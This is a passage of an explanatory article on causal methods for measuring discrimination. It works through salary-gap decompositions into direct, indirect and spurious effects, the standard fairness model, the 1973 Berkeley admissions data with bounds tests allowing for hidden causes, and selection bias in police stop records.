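This is 0 for an arrow that appears in all of them or none, 1 for an arrow in half of them, and about 0.47 for an arrow in 90%. The overall figure is the average across the arrows that appear at least once.

The first test used invented data with a protected attribute *A* and two other variables, *X*₁ and *X*₂. The last column gives the share of people rejected by one of the classifiers, a logistic regression, who would have been accepted with the other value of *A*. The 95% interval across diagrams is in brackets.

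| What the auditor assumes | Diagrams | Entropy | Rejections that would change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 327 | 0.77 | 21% (0 to 60%) |
| *A* comes first | 109 | 0.37 | 58% (50 to 67%) |
| *A* comes first, with further restrictions | 100 | 0.15 | 58% (50 to 63%) |
| *A* does not affect *X*₁ | 209 | 0.54 | 0.4% (0 to 7%) |

Only 25 different DAGs are possible with three variables, so the 327 must include many repeats. We would get this total if 91 resamples produced the chain *A* — *X*₁ — *X*₂, whose class has three diagrams, and nine produced a triangle, whose class has six (91 × 3 + 9 × 6 = 327). Requiring *A* to come first leaves one diagram for each chain and two for each triangle, which makes 109 (91 × 1 + 9 × 2).

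This also explains the 21% in the first row. In the 118 of 327 diagrams where *A* affects *X*₁ directly, changing *A* reverses about 58% of the rejections. In nearly all the others it reverses none, so the average of 21% describes neither group well.

The last row shows how much a single assumption can change the result. Forbidding the arrow from *A* to *X*₁ doesn't remove the association between them, so the algorithm draws the arrow the other way, which fits the data equally well. *A* then has almost no effect on anything the classifier uses, and the audit clears the classifier with a narrow margin of error. Forbidding an arrow from *A* to *X*₂ instead gives a result close to the first row's, at 18% with an interval from 0 to 59%.

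With the COMPAS data, the auditors first assumed nothing and got 1,061 diagrams with an entropy of 0.59. They then placed race, age and sex before everything else and forbade arrows among those three, which left 352 diagrams and an entropy of 0.26. They tested three classifiers that predicted reoffending without using race. Among white defendants whom the classifiers had predicted would not reoffend, between 27% and 42% would have been predicted to reoffend had they been Black. For one classifier, every diagram gave the same figure to one decimal place, 28.8%.

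The hundreds of diagrams agree because race comes first in them. When an attribute has no causes in the diagram, its total effect on any later variable is the observed difference between the groups, as it was for salaries when management was a mediator. That total is the same whether prior convictions affect the severity of the current charge or the reverse. The Adult results fit this explanation. Putting sex, age, race and native country first raised the entropy from 0.50 to 0.67, which means the diagrams disagreed more, but the audit's conclusion changed from no discrimination, with high uncertainty, to unfairness against women, with high confidence.

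The narrow intervals therefore depend on the assumptions about which variables come first. Valério and colleagues forbid arrows among race, age and sex, which excludes the arrow that reversed the result for Binkytė and colleagues. They also assume no hidden common causes and no selection, although the COMPAS data cover only people who had already been charged with a crime. Their audit measures the effect of race on a prediction through all routes combined. Measuring how much of that effect runs through prior convictions requires knowing the arrows among the later variables, and the extra assumptions increased the entropy from 0.26 to 0.33 on the part of the diagram that follows from race.

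## Once a diagram is agreed, which of its paths count as discrimination?

Suppose everyone agrees that management is a mediator in the salary example, where group A is women and group B is men. Someone who thinks a firm is responsible only for unequal pay in the same job will find no discrimination against the women, since they earn more than the men at each level. Someone who thinks the firm is also responsible for its promotions will say that it costs the women €350. Both have to divide the gap between the causal paths before they can say how much of it is unfair.

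### Dividing the salary gap

Write *Y*(A, *m*) for the salary a person would have in group A at job level *m*, and *M*(A) for the job level that person would reach in group A. There are three standard effects, here with group B as the starting point:

controlled direct effect at *m* = E[*Y*(A, *m*)] − E[*Y*(B, *m*)]

natural direct effect = E[*Y*(A, *M*(B))] − E[*Y*(B, *M*(B))]

natural indirect effect = E[*Y*(B, *M*(A))] − E[*Y*(B, *M*(B))]

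The controlled direct effect compares the groups' pay with everybody at the same job level. It is +€100 if nobody is a manager and +€350 if everybody is. The natural direct effect leaves people in the jobs they would have had as men and changes only the pay scale. The natural indirect effect keeps the men's pay scale and gives people the jobs they would have had as women.

*Y*(A, *M*(B)) is an odd quantity, because the firm would have to treat the same person as a woman when setting her salary and as a man when deciding on her promotion. Plečko and Bareinboim acknowledge that nobody can bring this about in the real world, but under certain assumptions we can calculate its average. We take the women's salaries and weight them by the men's mix of jobs:

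E[*Y*(A, *M*(B))] = Σ E[salary | A, *m*] × P(*m* | B) = 0.6 × 3,100 + 0.4 × 5,850 = 4,200

Doing this for every combination gives four averages:

| | Men's job mix | Women's job mix |
|---|---|---|
| Women's pay scale | €4,200 | €3,650 |
| Men's pay scale | €4,000 | €3,500 |

The total effect is the fall in average pay from €4,000, with the pay scale and jobs as they would be for men, to €3,650, with both as they would be for women. If we change the pay scale first, the average rises by €200, then falls by €550 when we change the jobs. If we change the jobs first, it falls by €500, then rises by €150 when we change the pay scale. Both splits add up to −€350, and the payroll gives us no reason to prefer either.

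They differ because women's pay advantage is larger among managers (€350) than among other staff (€100). The average advantage is therefore larger with the men's job mix, which has more managers. For the same reason, the natural direct and indirect effects as defined above don't add up to the total of −€350. Both are measured from €4,000, and together they come to 200 − 500 = −€300. The remaining −€50 comes from changing pay and jobs together, and would be zero if women's advantage were the same at both job levels.

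Plečko and Bareinboim propose averaging the two splits to avoid choosing a starting point. This gives a direct effect of +€175 and an indirect effect of −€525. Adjusting for management earlier also gave €175, but the two results match exactly only because the two groups are the same size.

### What the calculation assumes

For the total effect, we only had to assume that group has no hidden common cause with salary. The direct and indirect effects also require that group and management have no hidden common cause, and that management and salary have none. For the natural effects, we must also assume that group doesn't affect any common cause of management and salary. A training course would break this assumption if the firm offered it mostly to men and it helped people get both promotions and raises.

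A hidden common cause of management and salary, such as experience, can make the direct effect of sex appear reversed. Suppose that men and women at a firm are equally experienced on average, but that the firm promotes women only if they are very experienced. Its women managers might then have five more years of experience than its male managers. If each year is worth €100 in salary, the women ought to earn €500 more than the men. If they earn only €350 more, the firm is underpaying them by €150, even though they earn more than the men. Management is a collider here because both sex and experience affect it, so comparing only managers creates a difference in experience between men and women that doesn't exist among the staff as a whole.

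The total effect is still −€350, because experience doesn't affect anyone's sex. Plečko and Bareinboim note that, in general, data may determine a total effect but not its indirect part. Even randomly assigning the attribute, as an audit study does with names, wouldn't solve this problem, because it wouldn't remove a hidden common cause of the mediator and the outcome.

A direct effect of zero doesn't prove that a decision-maker ignores a protected attribute. In one of Plečko and Bareinboim's examples, a company is 20 percentage points less likely to hire a young woman than a young man, and 20 points less likely to hire an older man than an older woman. Half of the population is older, so the two gaps cancel out and the natural direct effect of sex is zero, even though the company considers every applicant's sex. Calculating the effect separately for each age group reveals the gaps.

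### Rules for labelling the paths

The salary example has only two paths. To compare the main rules, we need a firm with a few more. Suppose that its women work four fewer hours a week than its men. Each weekly hour adds €60 to monthly pay and one percentage point to the chance of being a manager, and being a manager adds €2,000. Among people with the same hours, women are six points less likely to be managers. Among people with the same hours and rank, women earn €50 less. If these effects simply add up, we can find the effect along each path by multiplying along its arrows:

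| Path | Calculation | Monthly loss to women |
|---|---|---|
| sex → pay | 50 | €50 |
| sex → hours → pay | 4 × 60 | €240 |
| sex → rank → pay | 0.06 × 2,000 | €120 |
| sex → hours → rank → pay | 4 × 0.01 × 2,000 | €80 |

The total is €490.

Some people hold that only the direct path is unfair. On this view, an employer must not treat a woman differently from a man in the same situation, which includes having the same hours and rank. The unfair part of this gap would then be €50. Pearl read the American appeals court's test this way. In the 2023 version of their paper, Plečko and Bareinboim describe the absence of a direct effect as the minimal requirement of fairness.

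One problem with this rule is that "direct" only means that the path bypasses the mediators somebody has drawn. An analyst who left rank out of the diagram would find a direct effect of €170, because the €120 that runs through rank would count as direct. An analyst who added the supervisor's opinion of each worker might find no direct effect, even if the supervisors think less of women because they are women. The firm behaves the same way in all three cases. People who want to condemn only direct discrimination therefore have to decide which mediators describe the worker's situation and which describe the employer's treatment of the worker.

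Others hold that every path is unfair. A woman at this firm would earn €490 more if she were a man, and they consider that loss unfair even where it comes through her hours or her rank. The original definition of counterfactual fairness, from Kusner and colleagues' *Counterfactual Fairness* (2017), also treats every path as unfair. The drawback is that this rule makes no exception for genuine job requirements, such as a licence for driving a lorry.

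People who think every path is unfair also shouldn't rely on the total effect alone. Plečko and Bareinboim describe a company where women perform better than men and earn more for it, but an executive's unconscious bias lowers their pay by the same amount. The total effect of sex on pay is zero, and each woman earns what she would have earned as a man. But as a man she would have performed worse, so she is underpaid for her work.

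A third group labels some paths unfair and accepts the rest. Nabi and Shpitser take this approach, identifying discrimination with certain path-specific effects. Chiappa's *Path-Specific Counterfactual Fairness* (2018) applies it to individuals. A decision is fair to a person if it would have been the same had the protected attribute been different along the unfair paths only. *Causal Conceptions of Fairness and their Consequences* (2022) explains how to compute the counterfactual decision. We go through the variables in causal order, passing on the changed value of the attribute along the unfair paths and the person's actual value along all the others. If we label every path unfair, the result is counterfactual fairness.

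Someone might accept that people who work fewer hours should earn less, but object to the firm counting short hours against them in promotion decisions. For them, the only acceptable path is sex → hours → pay, and the unfair part of the gap is 50 + 120 + 80 = €250. To calculate what a particular woman would earn without the unfair paths, we would work out her rank from the hours she would have worked as a man, then her pay from that rank and her actual hours.

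This calculation uses two values of her hours, only one of which ever occurs. Records don't generally show how the two are related in the same person, and we got an answer here only by assuming that the effects add up. So even when the moral distinction between paths is clear, we may not be able to measure it from the records. Nabi and Shpitser acknowledge in *Fair Inference On Outcomes* that if the data don't determine the path-specific effect somebody regards as discrimination, removing it requires further assumptions.

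### Resolving variables and proxies

*Avoiding Discrimination through Causal Reasoning* (Kilbertus et al., 2017) labels variables instead of paths. It calls a variable "resolving" if the protected attribute influences it in a way that we accept as non-discriminatory. A decision shows unresolved discrimination if any path leads from the attribute to the decision without passing through a resolving variable, so a path counts as discriminatory unless someone justifies a variable on it.

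If hours is the resolving variable, both paths through it are cleared of discrimination. This leaves sex → pay and sex → rank → pay, together worth €170. If rank is the resolving variable, sex → pay and sex → hours → pay remain, together worth €290. But someone who thinks hours can justify lower pay but not the refusal of a promotion can't express that view by labelling variables. They want to clear sex → hours → pay but not sex → hours → rank → pay. Calling hours resolving would clear both, and without that label sex → hours → pay would count as discrimination.

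Kilbertus and colleagues also offer a definition that starts from the opposite presumption, that a path is acceptable unless it runs through a proxy. A proxy is a consequence of the protected attribute, such as a person's name, that we think should not affect the decision. Proxy discrimination occurs if intervening to change the proxy would change the decision. An audit study can test for this when the proxy is a name.

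At our firm, somebody might regard working hours as a proxy for sex. One extra hour raises pay by €60 directly and by another €20 through the chance of promotion, so a difference of four hours is worth €320. This is the same €320 that disappears from the complaint when hours is a resolving variable. The unfair part of the €490 gap now depends on the rule as follows:

| What counts as unfair | Unfair part |
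|---|---|
| Only the direct path | €50 |
| Every path that doesn't pass through hours | €170 |
| Every path except sex → hours → pay | €250 |
| Only the paths that pass through hours | €320 |
| Every path | €490 |

No formula determines which paths count as discrimination, so someone has to choose before the calculations can start. The calculations work equally well for any choice. Like Nabi and Shpitser, later work leaves the choice open. According to *Fair Risk Minimization under Causal Path-Specific Effect Constraints* (2024), it depends on ethical standards and the context. *Learning Optimal Fair Policies* (2018) points out that the method can accommodate any choice, provided the data determine the effects.

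Makhlouf, Zhioua and Palamidessi (2020), in *Survey on Causal-based Machine Learning Fairness Notions*, examine 19 causal definitions of fairness and offer a guide to choosing one for a given situation. They warn that the wrong choice may make a fair decision look unfair or fail to detect an unfair one. We can apply that warning only if we already know which decisions are fair, and people disagree about that in the example of hours and promotion.

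### The standard fairness model

Labelling individual paths requires a complete diagram, and people may not agree on every arrow in one. Plečko and Bareinboim's standard fairness model requires less. It sorts the variables into just four groups, which are the protected attribute, the confounders, the mediators and the outcome:

attribute → mediators → outcome

attribute → outcome

confounders → mediators

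confounders → outcome

attribute ↔ confounders

The double-headed arrow means that the attribute and the confounders are associated for some reason outside the diagram, such as a city's history of segregation. The model doesn't specify the arrows between variables in the same group, because Plečko and Bareinboim prove that these make no difference to the average effects they calculate. It does assume that no hidden variable affects variables in two different groups, apart from whatever links the attribute to the confounders.

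The disparity then has three parts:

disparity = direct effect + indirect effect + spurious effect

The direct and indirect effects together make up the total effect. The spurious effect is the part of the disparity that comes from the confounders rather than from the attribute.

Plečko and Bareinboim treat a direct effect as evidence of disparate treatment, and an indirect or spurious effect as evidence of disparate impact unless the variables responsible for it belong to a "business-necessity set". This set lists the variables that the decision-maker may use because the business needs them, even though they disadvantage a group. In the basic model, it can contain nothing, the confounders, the mediators or both. If it is empty, all three parts of the disparity count against the decision-maker. If it contains both the confounders and the mediators, only the direct effect does. The 2023 version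 of the paper describes these two cases as the ends of a spectrum, with business necessity determining where a case falls. The method takes the set as an input, and courts or whoever else is responsible decide what goes into it.

For Plečko and Bareinboim, a spurious effect can count as discrimination even though it isn't an effect of the protected attribute. They have in mind cases like redlining, where a lender rejects people because of their zip code. They don't claim that race determines zip code or the reverse, but the practice still mainly affects certain minorities.

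They also give an example in which whether a spurious effect is unfair depends on facts outside the data. A company hires accountants using a test. Women do better on it than men of the same age, and older candidates do better than younger ones. But women tend to leave the profession earlier, so the women who apply are younger. An indirect effect of 14 percentage points in women's favour cancels out a spurious effect of 14 points against them, so the company hires men and women at equal rates. Plečko and Bareinboim think the spurious effect might be acceptable if the women left willingly for other careers, but could reasonably count as unfair if adverse conditions drove them out.

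Another limitation of the basic model is that a business-necessity set must include or exclude whole groups of variables. Plečko and Bareinboim imagine a lawsuit over the risk scores in Broward County, where they attribute about 5.3 percentage points of the racial disparity to the mediators and 4.3 to the confounders. The judge permits the use of age, prior convictions and the severity of the charge, but not sex or juvenile offences. Age and sex are both confounders, and prior convictions and juvenile offences are both mediators, so the ruling allows only part of each group. Applying it requires a separate estimate of how much each variable contributes to the disparity.

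*Automatic Causal Fairness Analysis with LLM-Generated Reporting* (Berarducci, Rossetto and colleagues, 2026) gives formulas for this, which switch the variables over one at a time and record how much each step changes the result. As with the salary gap, the order of the steps can affect the answer. The paper proves that the order of the mediators makes no difference if the model is linear and the mediators are independent of one another once we hold the attribute and the confounders fixed, but it has no such guarantee for confounders.

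### Moving a variable from one group to another

The four groups make it easy to see what is at stake when somebody reclassifies a variable. In the salary example, management was first a mediator and then a confounder. Here are the parts of the €350 gap in each case, using the average of the two splits for the mediator:

| Management is a | Direct | Indirect | Spurious | Disparity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
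| Confounder | +€175 | €0 | −€525 | −€350 |
| Mediator | +€175 | −€525 | €0 | −€350 |

The €525 is labelled differently depending on whether management is a confounder or a mediator, but the amount stays the same, apart from a small shift if the groups are unequal in size. Suppose that a business-necessity set contains the confounders but not the mediators, because the firm's owners think they should answer only for the effects of the attribute. The €525 is then acceptable if management is a confounder, and evidence of disparate impact if management is a mediator. Management is clearly not a confounder if the attribute is sex, but other variables are harder to classify.

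Berarducci and colleagues built a tool that applies the standard fairness model automatically and has a language model write up the results. They tried it twice on the Adult census data, measuring how much more likely women were than men to have a low income. The first analysis treated education as a confounder and working hours as a mediator. The disparity was about 19 percentage points, of which the direct effect of gender accounted for about 16. The second analysis treated native country and "relationship" (a person's position in their household) as confounders, and hours and occupation as mediators. The disparity was 17.4 points, and the total effect of gender was only 0.5. The other 97% of the disparity was spurious, and nearly all of that came from relationship. They concluded that there was no substantial discrimination.

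That conclusion depends on classifying relationship as a confounder, which is hard to defend. In the Adult data, the categories of this variable include "husband" and "wife". A person's sex largely determines which of these they can be, so an arrow should run from sex to relationship. Adjusting for relationship also makes little sense, because it means comparing men and women in the same category, and there are hardly any women among the husbands or men among the wives.

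If we move relationship to the mediators, the only confounder left is native country, which accounted for 0.02 points of the disparity in the second analysis. If its share stays that small, nearly all of the 17.4 points would count as an effect of gender. Plečko and Bareinboim treated marital and family status as mediators when they analysed American census data from 2018, in which men earned $14,000 a year more than women. They estimated a direct effect of about $10,000 and an indirect effect of about $5,000. They used different data from Berarducci and colleagues and measured income differently, so the choice of mediators doesn't fully explain the difference in results.

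Calling relationship a mediator doesn't settle whether the path through it is unfair. Some couples decide between themselves that the husband will work longer hours and the wife will look after the children. Some employers pay husbands more because they assume husbands have a family to support. Many people would accept the first as a reason for a difference in income and reject the second, but in this diagram both are part of the same path from gender through relationship to income. To label one fair and the other unfair, we would have to draw them separately, and the census data doesn't record why employers paid people what they did.

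## Did Berkeley discriminate against women in its 1973 graduate admissions?

The standard example in research on causal diagrams and discrimination is graduate admissions at the University of California, Berkeley. For autumn 1973, the university admitted about 44% of the 8,442 men and 35% of the 4,321 women who completed applications. Bickel, Hammel and O'Connell (1975), in *Sex Bias in Graduate Admissions*, calculated that 277 more women would have got in if the university had filled the same number of places but admitted men and women at equal rates.

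Departments chose their own students, so the three researchers looked for the departments responsible. Sixteen of the 101 had no women applicants or rejected nobody. Among the other 85, four had a statistically significant bias against women, but together they admitted only 26 fewer women than they would have if they had admitted men and women at equal rates. Six had a significant bias against men, and by the same measure admitted 64 too few.

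The missing 277 women were not the work of a few bad departments. Women had mostly applied to departments that were hard to get into. They were almost two-thirds of the applicants to English, for instance, but 2% of the applicants to mechanical engineering. Bickel and colleagues illustrate the effect with two invented departments:

| | Men admitted | Women admitted |
|---|---|---|
| Machismatics | 200 of 400 (50%) | 100 of 200 (50%) |
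| Social warfare | 50 of 150 (33%) | 150 of 450 (33%) |
| Both | 250 of 550 (45%) | 250 of 650 (38%) |

Each department treats men and women equally, but most of the women apply to the harder one, which leaves them seven points behind overall.

For the real departments, Bickel and colleagues calculated how many women each would have admitted if it had accepted them at its overall rate. The total was 1,433, but the departments actually admitted 1,493, or 60 more. In the four previous years the difference was never more than 25 either way, which could easily be chance. The researchers concluded that the campus as a whole had not discriminated against women applicants. No lawsuit or federal investigation followed, according to the chapter *Mediation* in Pearl and Mackenzie's *The Book of Why* (2018).

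### What a comparison within departments measures

The conclusion rests on this diagram:

sex → department → admission

sex → admission

Department is a mediator, so comparing men and women who applied to the same department blocks the path through department and leaves the direct effect of sex on the decision. Pearl and Mackenzie think this was the right comparison if the diagram is correct, because they follow the appeals court's test and equate discrimination with the direct effect.

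Freedman, Pisani and Purves (1998), in *Sex Bias in Graduate Admissions?*, give the figures for the six largest departments, which received over a third of the applications:

| Department | Men admitted | Women admitted |
|---|---|---|
| A | 62% of 825 | 82% of 108 |
| B | 63% of 560 | 68% of 25 |
| C | 37% of 325 | 34% of 593 |
| D | 33% of 417 | 35% of 375 |
| E | 28% of 191 | 24% of 393 |
| F | 6% of 373 | 7% of 341 |

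Overall, these six admitted 44.5% of the men and 30.4% of the women, according to R Documentation's *Student Admissions at UC Berkeley*.

The size of the direct effect depends on whose choices of department we hold fixed. If women had kept their choices but been admitted at each department's rate for men, about 30% would have got in, the same as in reality. If men had kept theirs but been admitted at the rates for women, their overall admission rate would have risen by about seven points, mostly because of department A, which was popular with men and admitted a much larger share of women than of men. Freedman and colleagues weight each department by its total number of applicants, which gives admission rates of 39% for men and 43% for women. On this diagram, the direct effect of being a woman was therefore either zero or an advantage of four or seven points.

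Bickel and colleagues point out that an average over departments can hide biases that cancel out. They therefore also looked at each department over five years, and found that two of the 94 had admitted clearly fewer women than expected. In one, they thought the likely reason was a drive to recruit minority students, most of whom turned out to be men.

### Kruskal's objection

Bickel and colleagues had to assume that the men and women applying in any given field were equally well qualified. They considered checking this against test scores and grades, but saw enormous practical difficulties. William Kruskal, a statistician at the University of Chicago, raised a related objection in a letter to Bickel. Something the researchers hadn't adjusted for, such as an applicant's state of residence, might affect both the choice of department and the admissions decision.

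To show how much this could matter, Kruskal imagined a university with two departments that admit every man from the state, every woman from outside it, and nobody else. We can try this rule on machismatics and social warfare. If half of the men and half of the women applying to machismatics live in the state, the rule admits 200 men and 100 women, as in the table. It also reproduces the figures for social warfare if a third of the men come from inside the state and a third of the women from outside. All 1,200 applicants would have received the opposite decision if they had been the other sex, yet comparing men and women within each department shows no difference in admission rates.

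Adjusting for state of residence as well as department does reveal a gap between men's and women's admission rates. Of the 1,200 applicants, 650 live in the state. When both rates are weighted to match the mix of departments and residency among all applicants, they are 54% for men and 46% for women.

Pearl and Mackenzie explain the general problem with a diagram that has one more variable:

sex → department → admission

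sex → admission

department ← state → admission

Department is now a collider as well as a mediator, so state distorts the comparison within departments, as experience did among the managers in the salary example. To isolate the direct effect, we would have to adjust for both department and state.

Academic preparation is a more worrying possible confounder than state of residence. Suppose women applied to engineering only if they were exceptionally good at mathematics, while men applied with ordinary grades. Equal admission rates would then hide a higher standard for women, as in the law school example. Department A admitted 82% of the women who applied, but only 108 of its 933 applicants were women. Without knowing how well prepared those women were, we can't say whether 82% was generous.

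Bickel replied that adjusting for the unit that makes a decision is different from adjusting for a criterion it uses. This is a reasonable point about who should answer for a decision, but it doesn't remove the hidden common cause. Bickel also saw "a nonstatistical question here: What do we mean by bias?" Kruskal doubted that any study without an experiment could clear the university and called the problem "perhaps insoluble".

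Pearl and Mackenzie say the problem has since been solved. They call the underlying mistake the "Mediation Fallacy", which is comparing people who happen to share a value of the mediator as if someone had assigned it to them. The diagram tells an analyst what to measure, but the published Berkeley figures record only sex, department and decision, so we can't adjust for state of residence or preparation even if we know we should. An experiment with fictitious application forms would have avoided this difficulty, but it can no longer be done for the 1973 admissions.

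### A test that allows for hidden causes

Bhadane, Mooij and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Berkeley Admissions data*, asked what we can learn from those three variables without assuming that the hidden cause is absent. Their diagram is Pearl and Mackenzie's with "state" replaced by *U*, which stands for any unmeasured common causes of department and admission. They assume that sex shares no hidden cause with department or admission. They also use the order of events to rule out reversed arrows, such as one from department to sex.

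If we delete the arrow from sex to admission, sex becomes an instrumental variable, which is a variable that affects the outcome only through one other variable and shares no hidden cause with either. The randomly assigned vouchers for moving north would be an instrument for the effect of district on loans, as long as the lender ignored the vouchers themselves. Economists normally use instruments to estimate an effect, but Bhadane and colleagues use the diagram to test whether the deleted arrow could be absent.

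The test relies on an inequality that Pearl published in 1995. If sex has no direct effect on department C's decisions, then whether C would admit a given Berkeley applicant would not depend on the applicant's sex, even if they actually applied to another department. The share of all applicants whom C would admit, *q*, is then the same for men and women, because *U* is unrelated to sex.

The men who applied to C and got in are among those whom C would admit, so they make up at most *q* of all the men. The women who applied to C and failed are among those whom C would reject, so they make up at most 1 − *q* of all the women. Adding the two gives:

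P(applied to C and admitted | man) + P(applied to C and rejected | woman) ≤ 1

The same argument works with the sexes swapped, so there are two inequalities for each of the six departments, twelve in all. If the true proportions violate any of them, sex must have a direct effect, assuming the rest of the diagram is correct.

In department C, the admitted men were 4.5% of all the men in the table, and the rejected women were 21.3% of all the women. These shares add up to 0.26, which is the largest of the twelve sums and below the limit of 1.

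**Bounds on the effect.** The same reasoning limits how large the direct effect could be. Consider the controlled direct effect for department C, which is the difference sex would make to the chance of admission if everybody applied to C. We know C's decisions only for the 12% of men and 32% of women who did apply there. Things would be worst for women if C had rejected every woman who applied elsewhere and accepted every man who did. It would then admit 11.0% of women and 92.4% of men. In the opposite case it would admit 78.7% of women and 4.5% of men. In general, the effect of being a woman lies between these two values:

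lowest = P(C, admitted | woman) + P(C, rejected | man) − 1

highest = 1 − P(C, rejected | woman) − P(C, admitted | man)

For department C, the range is −81 to +74 percentage points, and the ranges for the other five departments are wider. A range includes zero exactly when the two inequalities for that department hold.

Bhadane and colleagues prove that the same inequalities result from a narrower question, which is whether the people who actually applied to a department would have had the same chance there if they had been of the other sex. This version avoids asking how an English department would treat engineers, which might seem strange. Pearl and Mackenzie make a similar complaint about an experiment that would force a would-be engineer to apply to history.

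The 4,526 applicants give only estimates of the underlying proportions, so the researchers used a Bayesian test to allow for chance. They began with a prior distribution that favoured no particular set of proportions for the 24 combinations of sex, department and decision, and updated it with the actual counts. Then they drew a million sets of proportions from the updated distribution, and every set satisfied the inequalities. This puts the probability that the inequalities hold above 99.999%, and the choice of prior barely affected the result.

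### Why the answer is "undecidable"

Bhadane and colleagues conclude that these data can't show whether the admissions were fair, because the test can detect discrimination but can't rule it out. They prove that whenever the inequalities hold, some model without an arrow from sex to admission fits the data exactly. Models with the arrow can fit the same data too, so a larger sample wouldn't help, as with the two loan diagrams.

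The test couldn't have detected discrimination at Berkeley either. The sum for a department can't exceed the share of men who applied there plus the share of women who applied there. Among the six departments, that total is highest for C, at 44%. So even if all six had accepted every man and rejected every woman, the figures would have passed the test. To explain such figures without discrimination, every man would have to have chosen a department that was going to accept him whatever his sex, and every woman one that was going to reject her whatever hers. Nobody would believe this, but the test allows it because it puts no limit on how strongly *U* can affect people's choices and their chances. We can therefore learn very little from the million draws about how Berkeley made its decisions. "Undecidable" means that the data and the diagram don't settle the question by themselves. One explanation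 may still be more plausible than the other.

A Dutch university awarded its PhDs with distinction to 6.57% of men and 3.68% of women between 2011 and 2021, and the gap remained when the researchers compared students in the same field. By the simpler method, which assumes that nothing hidden affects both the choice of field and the award, this is evidence of unfairness. When the researchers allowed for hidden causes, the data could not settle the question, as with Berkeley. Because distinctions were so rare, the inequalities could be violated only if more than nine-tenths of the men or of the women were in a single field.

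Even if there were no hidden common causes, admission rates couldn't prove that sex played no part. A department could toss a coin for each applicant, then admit men on heads and women on tails. Sex would affect every decision, but both groups would have a 50% chance of admission. Bhadane and colleagues give a mathematical example that works this way, though it is a far-fetched description of an admissions committee.

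The data might also be unrepresentative because they cover only six departments and only people who applied to Berkeley. Bhadane and colleagues argue that allowing for this selection can't settle whether Berkeley discriminated, since it adds possible explanations and rules none out.

### What the university might still answer for

Even if the missing records showed that no department had treated women differently from men, women would still have had a lower chance of getting into Berkeley because of the path through department. Bhadane and colleagues note that much of the literature on this case assumes that only the direct path is unfair, and that this assumption has critics.

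Bickel and colleagues traced the path through department back to applicants' earlier education. Departments that required more mathematics tended to be easier to get into. They suggested that this was partly because people without the mathematics crowded into the other departments, and partly because humanities students took longer to finish, which left fewer places for new students. They wrote that women "are shunted by their socialization and education" towards crowded and poorly funded fields. Pearl and Mackenzie add that such circumstances were outside Berkeley's control and so wouldn't be discrimination by the university.

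That is fair as far as schools are concerned, but a university has a good deal of control over how many places each department gets. Machismatics has 300 places for 600 applicants, and social warfare has 200 places for 600. If the university moved 50 places from machismatics to social warfare, both departments would admit 42% of their applicants and the gap between men and women would vanish, without any committee changing how it judged applicants. The university may have had good reasons for the original division, such as research grants that pay for machismatics students, or it may have cut social warfare because it was full of women. A comparison within departments would give the same result in either case.

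The diagram would not show the difference either, because its variables describe applicants, and the number of places is the same for everyone who applies to a given department. The arrow from department to admission therefore includes the effect of the administration's decision. To study that decision, we would have to compare departments or universities instead of individual applicants.

Berkeley may also have influenced where women applied. The UC Berkeley Academic Senate's *Report of the Committee on Senate Policy* quotes a 1969 message in which the committee said that only 15 women were full professors there. One woman might have avoided a department because no women taught in it, or because it was known for treating women students badly. Another might have preferred English to engineering. A causal diagram represents both choices with the same arrow from sex to department, although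 the university bears some responsibility for the first and none for the second.

How much the hidden common cause matters depends on which of these paths a person thinks is unfair. It doesn't matter to someone who objects to every path, because nothing in the 2025 diagram confounds sex with admission, and so the total effect of being a woman is the original gap of about ten percentage points. Bhadane and colleagues prove that counterfactual fairness in its original form, which counts every path as unfair, requires equal admission rates even when *U* is present. If the diagram is right, the admissions were unfair by that definition. Someone who objects only to the direct path can't get an answer from these data, and would also need to know the applicants' qualifications and whatever else affected both their choices and their chances of admission. Someone who accepts the choices women made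 freely, but not the ones Berkeley discouraged, would need all of that and the reason each woman applied where she did.

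## How do courts and researchers decide what may be controlled for?

Berkeley kept records of the applicants it rejected, but police departments usually have no record of the people officers saw and didn't stop, so most studies of police force compare only people who were stopped. Knox, Lowe and Mummolo (2020), in *Administrative Records Mask Racially Biased Policing*, argue that this comparison hides discrimination because race can affect who gets stopped.

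### Police records and the people officers leave alone

Suppose officers see 1,000 Black people and 1,000 white people. In each group, 100 people are committing an assault, 200 are jaywalking and the rest are doing nothing unusual. The officers stop everyone who commits an assault, but only the Black jaywalkers. They use force in half of the assault stops and a tenth of the jaywalking stops, regardless of race.

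| | Black people | White people |
|---|---|---|
| Seen by officers | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Stopped for assault | 100 | 100 |
| Stopped for jaywalking | 200 | 0 |
| Experienced force | 50 + 20 = 70 | 50 |
| Force per stop | 23% | 50% |
| Force per person seen | 7% | 5% |

Among all the people the officers see, the risk of force is higher for Black people. But a researcher who has only the stop records would conclude that officers are more than twice as likely to use force on white people, because the jaywalking stops rarely lead to force and so bring down the Black rate per stop.

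Knox and colleagues draw this diagram:

race → stop → force

race → force

stop ← suspicion → force

"Suspicion" stands for anything missing from the records that makes an officer more likely both to stop someone and to use force. In the example, suspicion depends on what the person was doing. Being stopped is both a mediator and a collider, like being a manager in the salary example, and the records include only people who were stopped.

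Better records would solve only part of the problem. If they showed what each person was doing, we could compare Black and white people stopped for assault, and would find no racial gap in force. But 20 of the 300 Black people stopped experienced force after being stopped for jaywalking, and officers would not have stopped them had they been white. Under an estimand that asks what would have happened had a white person been in the same encounter from the start, those 20 cases count as an effect of race on force. They don't count if we take the stop as given and ask only how the officer behaved afterwards.

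Knox and colleagues mainly want to answer the first question. Write *ρ* for the share of stops of Black people that officers would not have made if the person had been white. Among the Black people stopped, the effect of race on force is then:

effect = force rate in Black stops − (1 − *ρ*) × force rate in white stops

The second term is how often these people would have experienced force had they been white. In the example, *ρ* is two-thirds, so the effect is 23.3% − ⅓ × 50% = 6.7%, or 20 people out of 300.

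*ρ* can't be estimated from the stop records, since almost any value fits them. Knox and colleagues therefore took it from earlier research on New York. One study implied that about 32% of stops of Black people were discriminatory. In another, officers found evidence of the suspected crime on 3.8% of white suspects but only 2.5% of Black suspects. Suppose that the Black people whom officers would have stopped even if they had been white had evidence on them as often as the white suspects did. If the other stops of Black people never turned up evidence, they would have to make up 1 − 2.5/3.8 = 34% of the total to bring the rate down to 2.5%, and more if they sometimes did.

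The New York records cover about five million stops between 2003 and 2013, and 779,894 uses of force against Black and Hispanic people. The usual method, which compares their stops with similar stops of white people, implies that about 10% of those uses of force would not have happened to white people. After the correction, the figure is 39%, or about 307,000 incidents. In a *Corrigendum* (2026), Knox and colleagues reported that a coding error had slightly changed the figures for Black people in one table but had not affected their conclusions.

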